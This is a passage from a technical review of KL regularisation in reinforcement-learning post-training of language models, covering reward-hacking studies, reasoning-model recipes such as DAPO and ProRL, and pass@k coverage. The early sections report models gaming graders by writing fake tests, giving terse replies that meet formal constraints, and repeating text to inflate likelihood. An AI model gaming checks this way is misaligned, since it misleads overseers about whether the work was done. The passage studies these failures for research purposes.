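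| GRPO without regularisation | 45.4% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with a policy KL penalty | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with KL under a different prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Without regularisation, about 90% of the wrong answers came with a fake test. Fake tests also spread to other prompts, and their rate reached 53.6% under one that forbade them.

The ordinary KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05, eliminated the hacking but also most of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it worked largely by preventing useful change. The average figures fit that conclusion, but the evidence is limited because the unregularised run's 45.4% has a spread of ±6.3 points and the table covers only one KL weight. A smaller weight might have blocked the exploit and preserved more of the accuracy gain.

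The last row also uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Training rewards the model under the programmer prompt, but the penalty compares it with the original model on responses written under the default prompt. This leaves the policy freer to change under the programmer prompt. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that fake tests still become rare enough that training seldom samples and reinforces them. Whether or not they are right, the result is evidence against the view that a KL penalty can suppress hacking only by stopping the policy from learning.

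### Instruction following with the KL weight reduced to zero

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied a grader that accurately checks whether a response meets a formal constraint, such as containing exactly five numbers, but not whether it answers the request. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when there was no constraint but replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," when there was one, and the grader passed that reply.

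The second measure was a quality rating from 1 to 10 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Across five training configurations, reinforcement learning on the grader's verdict raised the share of constraints met from 27% to 45% on average, but lowered the quality rating from 4.5 to 3.0. A further experiment on Qwen3-1.7B varied the KL weight from 0 to 0.05.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints met | Quality |
|---|---|---|
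| None | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Grader's reward, KL weight 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Grader's reward, KL weight 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| CALIF, KL weight 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |
| Bonus for likelihood, no upper limit | 36.8% | 1.91 |

Across the range, larger KL weights preserved more quality but less of the improvement in the constraint score. At a weight of 0.05, quality returned to its starting level, and the constraint score nearly did too. This sweep answers the main objection to the coding study because it covers seven weights, and none preserved both the quality and the improvement.

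Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, also uses the frozen reference policy, to calculate how likely the response would be if the prompt contained the request without the constraint. A terse list of numbers, for example, is an unlikely answer to a request for an explanation. Before training, the reference policy writes two responses whose likelihoods serve as limits. The response that has to obey the constraint sets the lower limit, and the one that doesn't have to sets the upper limit. A response between the limits earns a small bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint, but a response above the upper limit earns nothing.

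The upper limit withholds reward from responses that are very likely under the reference policy, because training can exploit likelihood like any other proxy once it is part of the reward. In the experiment in the last row of the table, Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood, and the model learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the likelihood under the reference policy rose well above its starting level while quality collapsed.

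CALIF also worked with the KL weight at zero, so it did not need the explicit penalty to preserve quality. Distance from the reference policy may still matter, since CALIF uses that policy in its likelihood limits. The quality ratings also come from a language model, which may itself miss some flaws.

### Unfamiliar responses and fixed flaws

The reward in these experiments can be wrong for two reasons. A proxy trained on 30,000 pairs may misjudge a response because its training data included nothing similar. More labels of the right kind would correct the error, and until they are available it makes sense to avoid such responses. The coding grader has no training data. Its errors come from how it works, so it keeps accepting fake tests no matter how many it has already graded.

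No estimate of support can detect a flaw of that sort, because π_b describes the data a reward model learned from, and a program that counts numbers in a response has no such data. Researchers can substitute the reference policy, as both 2026 studies of graders did, but this shows only whether a response is unusual for the model. It worked in the coding study because the untrained model had a measured hacking rate of zero. If that model had written fake tests in a tenth of its answers, a policy that always wrote them would have had a KL divergence of only about 2.3, and a token threshold of 0.0001 would hardly have restricted it.

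Repetitive text is even harder to catch with a threshold on token probability, because each repeated word is highly probable given the ones before it. The response passes any such threshold, even if it is useless as a whole.

Learned reward models can have fixed flaws as well. If labellers favour longer answers, the proxy will overrate length even on responses like those in its training data, and BSPO will find the policy that scores best on that flawed proxy. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their method assumes a well-trained reward model. Experiments with a gold reward model can't reveal the problem, because they treat the gold model's preferences as correct by definition.

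The two kinds of error overlap when a fixed judge is accurate on ordinary outputs and wrong on rare ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses this with a simple model. Suppose a language model gives a bad output once in 1,000 responses, divided equally among 100 bad outputs. Good outputs are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives the bad ones +1. On samples from the original model, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. After KL-penalised training with λ = 0.1, the model gives a bad output 96% of the time.

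Checking the judge against experts before training may not help much if the experts see only the model's ordinary outputs. If each expert label corrects the judge only on the labelled output, a theorem shows that even with 71,000 labels there is a 95% chance that the retrained model still gives bad outputs at least 72% of the time. About 1,540 labels are enough, with the same probability, if the outputs come from the "envelope", a distribution based on the model that has already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. Real corrections generalise between similar outputs, so both label counts would be smaller in practice. In experiments with clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge on envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it on the original model's samples did not.

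Unlike a support constraint, this approach can repair a fixed flaw, because it adds new information about what people wanted. It needs experts who can recognise the flaw. It also assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues concede typically can't be verified.

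## Reports from large-scale training, with and without a KL penalty

In 2025, several groups published recipes for training reasoning models without a KL penalty. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a program checks the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, reports that most papers still include the penalty.

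### Recipes that drop or keep the penalty

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from near zero to 50%. They removed the KL term because a model that learns long reasoning can move far from its starting point, and they saw no need to prevent this. They did not test this choice separately. Their ablation adds five other changes, which together raise accuracy from 30% to 50%.

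In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using PPO and tested a KL penalty in the reward and in the training loss. Training without either gave the best average score on three benchmarks, and the model's responses also grew longer. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in omitting the penalty. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also omitted it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, to avoid constraining what their models learned.

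*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. ProRL, a method Liu and colleagues introduced the same year, does the same. The table includes InstructGPT for comparison.

| Recipe | Reward | KL penalty | Reference policy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Learned reward model | 0.02, in the reward | Fixed | To limit over-optimisation of the reward model |
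| *DAPO* | +1 if correct, −1 if not | None | None | Long reasoning moves the model far anyway |
| Hu and colleagues | 1 if correct, 0 if not | None | None | Better scores, faster training, fewer settings to tune |
| Yue and colleagues | 1 if correct, 0 if not | None, but 0.001 in one test | Fixed in that test | To avoid constraining learning |
| ProRL | Verifiable | In the loss | Reset periodically | To sustain exploration in long runs |

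*Scaling Up RL* suggests that the disagreement arises because the case for dropping KL often applies to base models before any supervised fine-tuning. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero started from such models, while ProRL started from a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger one's examples. But Hu and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, and it too did best without a KL term in the loss.

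The penalty does not seem to determine the final score. DeepSeek, whose recipe used KL regularisation according to Hu and colleagues, reached 47% on AIME 2024. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model and reached 48.1% and 50% without the penalty, in fewer training steps than DeepSeek. But the recipes differ in many other ways.

Dropping the KL penalty did not visibly damage general knowledge. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 74.4 on a harder version, while its base model scored 83.3 and 55.1. These tests don't measure how well the model writes or converses.

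### Charging for KL in the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT subtracted λ log(π/π_ref) from the reward at each token. GRPO, the algorithm that ProRL builds on, adds a separate term to the training loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, this term changes the weight on each token's gradient by

λ (π_ref/π − 1)

That is the result of differentiating the following estimate of the KL divergence and multiplying by −λ:

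z − log z − 1, where z = π_ref/π

The average of z over tokens sampled from the policy is 1, so the estimate and the log-ratio have the same average, KL(π‖π_ref). Unlike the log-ratio, the estimate is never negative for a single token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, the log-ratio is 1.61 and the estimate is 0.81. If the probabilities are swapped, the log-ratio is −1.61 and the estimate is 2.39.

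The estimate has the right average, but its gradient belongs to the other direction of KL. If the tokens come from the current policy, the average gradient is

λ Σ π (π_ref/π − 1) ∇log π = λ Σ π_ref ∇log π = −λ ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The −1 drops out because the probabilities sum to 1. Penalizing the log-ratio in the reward does give the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), so two reports that mention a KL penalty may describe different penalties.

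In the loss form, the weight pushing a token down never exceeds λ, however rare the token is under the reference policy. Like the forward KL in the three-action example, this gives weak protection against a policy that comes to favour something the reference almost never writes. The weight pushing a neglected token back up can be large, but it rarely applies. If the reference uses a token 10% of the time and the policy only 0.01%, the upward weight is 999λ, but training samples that token about once in 10,000 chances.

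### What a checkable reward changes

A program that checks the final answer against a known one applies the same rule to every response, however unusual. The reward therefore no longer contains the extrapolation error that the KL penalty was partly meant to limit.

The InstructGPT form of the penalty also becomes large for long responses. If the KL divergence between the policy and the reference is only 0.01 per token, it totals 100 over a 10,000-token response. At InstructGPT's weight of 0.02, the penalty is 2, which equals the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer in DAPO. GRPO's loss averages over tokens instead of summing, so its penalty does not grow with length in this way.

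In principle, a model can learn to answer correctly without moving so far from the reference. When a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/λ). With λ = 0.05, a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts would be solved 99.8% of the time. Always solving it would take a KL divergence of 13.8, for a penalty of only 0.69. The optimum also preserves the relative probabilities that the reference gives to the correct solutions. An exact optimiser would therefore lose little by keeping the penalty. But real training uses noisy gradients to change weights that all problems share, and much of the resulting movement is unnecessary for earning the reward.

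A program's check of the final answer is still a proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that such a check ignores how the model reached the answer, so training can reinforce guesses and fabricated reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to AIME problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. A model trained with reinforcement learning produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for four of six such problems. Its base model did so for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case.

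Graders can also have loopholes, like the one in the LeetCode experiment that rewarded fake tests. Hu and colleagues used a reward that only checked the answer, partly because more complicated rewards could allow hacking. *Scaling Up RL* gives overfitting to spurious rewards as one reason to keep the KL penalty.

### What else limits movement

PPO and GRPO both clip each update based on the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. Once the ratio leaves a set range, the token stops contributing to updates that would move it further in that direction. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before the model writes new responses. The limit has no effect on increases for a token with probability 0.9, because it would allow a probability of 1.08 and probabilities can't exceed 1.

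The DAPO researchers found that an upper limit of 1.2 held back unlikely tokens and contributed to entropy collapse, in which the model's responses to a problem become nearly identical. They raised the upper limit to 1.28 but kept the lower limit at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push tokens' probabilities to zero. These limits apply to each round separately, so they don't restrict how far the model can move over many rounds. A token with probability 0.01 can pass 0.5 after 22 rounds at a limit of 1.2, or 16 rounds at 1.28.

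Clipping never took effect in Open-Reasoner-Zero, because it made exactly one policy update for each batch of new responses, so the old and new probabilities were identical when it calculated the gradient. Small steps and a finite run limited the policy's movement. The 32-billion-parameter model had 1,200 updates with a learning rate of at most 0.000001, so with the optimiser it used, no single weight could change by much more than 0.0012. Stopping after a set number of updates limits how far the policy moves in much the same way as a penalty, as Gao and colleagues found with learned rewards.

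Sampling responses from the current policy limits which solutions training can reinforce. DAPO samples 16 responses to each problem and discards the problem if all are right or all are wrong, because comparing responses within the group then provides no training signal. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 15% of groups contain at least one correct response. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% of groups do. Before training, Hu and colleagues removed problems that a language model never solved. The effect is similar to a support constraint with a soft threshold, because training rarely reinforces solutions that the policy almost never writes. But this threshold depends on the current policy and can move as that policy improves.

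### Resetting the reference policy

*Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss in long runs, so that the policy hardly changes. It addresses this with resets, which copy the current policy into π_ref, bringing the divergence back to zero, and restart the optimiser. He et al. describe a related problem in PPO with a fixed reference, where the policy has to stay close to both the starting model and its own latest version. As these two models move apart, the set of policies close to both shrinks.

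Resets weaken the tie to the original model. Suppose training reaches the penalised optimum before each reset. The first optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(r/λ). With that policy as the new reference, the next is proportional to

π_ref exp(r/λ) × exp(r/λ) = π_ref exp(2r/λ)

After k such rounds, the policy is the same as a single round with weight λ/k would have produced. The penalty then mainly controls how fast the policy moves and gives little lasting protection against a flaw in the reward. If a grader keeps rewarding fake tests, each reset builds their current rate into the reference policy, and the penalty no longer discourages that rate.

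*Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL penalty prevented entropy collapse more reliably than DAPO's changes or a higher sampling temperature. This seems to conflict with Open-Reasoner-Zero's stable runs without a penalty, but the two projects used different starting models and algorithms.

### Measuring what a model can solve in k attempts

A model can become more accurate while losing the ability to solve some problems. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability s each time, its chance of doing so within k attempts is

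1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while the trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. The base model's pass@1 is 10% and the trained model's is 45%. With seven attempts per problem, the base model is ahead, with 52% against 50%, and with 50 attempts it reaches 99.5%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Models trained with DAPO and a similar method started nearly 30 points ahead but were eventually overtaken too. Trained models' responses were also highly probable under the base model, which suggests that training mostly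 made existing solutions more frequent.

With a large enough k, even random guessing succeeds. If a guess at an integer answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, 1,024 guesses include a correct one 64% of the time. But the result also held in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

The KL penalty can't be what kept these models close to their base models, because Yue and colleagues trained them without it. They used six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and all had similar results. When they added a penalty with weight 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower. If the penalty preserved variety, we would expect pass@128 to be higher. They don't explain this result, which comes from one test at one weight. If the penalty was in GRPO's usual form, it would rarely correct for neglected tokens, which might explain why it didn't help, but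 not why pass@128 fell.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes other penalties to counter the loss of diversity, including the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergence of each policy from a 50–50 blend of the two. If the base model takes two actions equally often and the trained model always takes the first, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22, while the forward KL is infinite. The method uses separate data to calculate the part of the penalty that concerns the base model's behaviour, rather than waiting for the trained model to write responses it has neglected.

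In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) interpret reinforcement learning on base models more favourably, as improving the models rather than just reranking their existing responses. Yue and colleagues tested models that this group had released and found the same crossover.

### Solutions gained and lost

Equal pass@k scores can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models problem by problem. A softmax gives every response some probability, so they defined a model's empirical support as the questions it answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. They used up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 elsewhere. After 8,192 failures, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700, but it may not be zero.

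The table gives the number of questions solved by each trained model and the model it started from.

| Trained model | Both | Only trained | Only starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
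| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of this turnover must be due to chance, since a question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts may go unsolved in the next sample. Chance could easily explain 23 losses against 16 gains, but not 175 against 48.

Most of the benefit came from questions that both the first ProRL model and its starting model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time in one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

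The ProRL results matter most for the argument about resets. Liu and colleagues presented prolonged training as a way to expand what a model can solve, especially where the starting model is weak. Some results support this. On three puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, and 39 of the second model's 48 gains were outside mathematics. But it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics. Four of the ProRL researchers also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, so this assessment does not come only from a rival group.

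ProRL's results also complicate the use of entropy as a sign of variety. The model's wording became more varied, with the average entropy of its token choices rising from 0.44 to 0.52, but its final answers became less varied, with their entropy falling from 1.30 to 0.66.

Longer training without a KL penalty did not help either. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through 300 steps of DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the number of newly solved questions fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number the model could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61. On two other benchmarks, the model solved more questions midway through training than it had before training, but fewer by the end.

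A model can learn from this kind of data without losing coverage. With the same Qwen model and problems, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8% of problems in one attempt and fine-tuning solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning solved 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%, which was below the original model's 63.2%. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k above the base model's at every k.

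A trained model can be just as useful despite these losses. A user who asks once benefits from higher pass@1, and most users cannot pick the one correct answer out of thousands. The losses matter more for further training, which can only reinforce solutions the model still produces.

### What training reports leave out

Hu and colleagues did test the penalty, but only on smaller models, so they have no run with the penalty to compare with their 32-billion-parameter run. Wu and colleagues compare complete recipes that differ in data, length and algorithm, and they acknowledge that finding which component causes a gain or loss would require changing one at a time. The comparison of fine-tuning with DAPO comes closest to this, but it doesn't vary the penalty.

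Published recipes are also a selected sample. A group whose model collapsed without a KL penalty would probably add one or change something else, and then publish the version that worked. Hu and colleagues mention "frustrating failures" while developing their recipe, but readers can't tell from a list of successful runs how often training without the penalty fails.

Companies disclose less about their strongest models. The DAPO paper says that OpenAI's o1 announcement and DeepSeek's R1 report conceal key technical details. The DAPO researchers' first attempt with GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%, and they suspected that the R1 report had omitted something important. Without the training details, outsiders can't know whether a closed model was trained with a KL penalty, how strong the penalty was, or what happened if the developers removed it.
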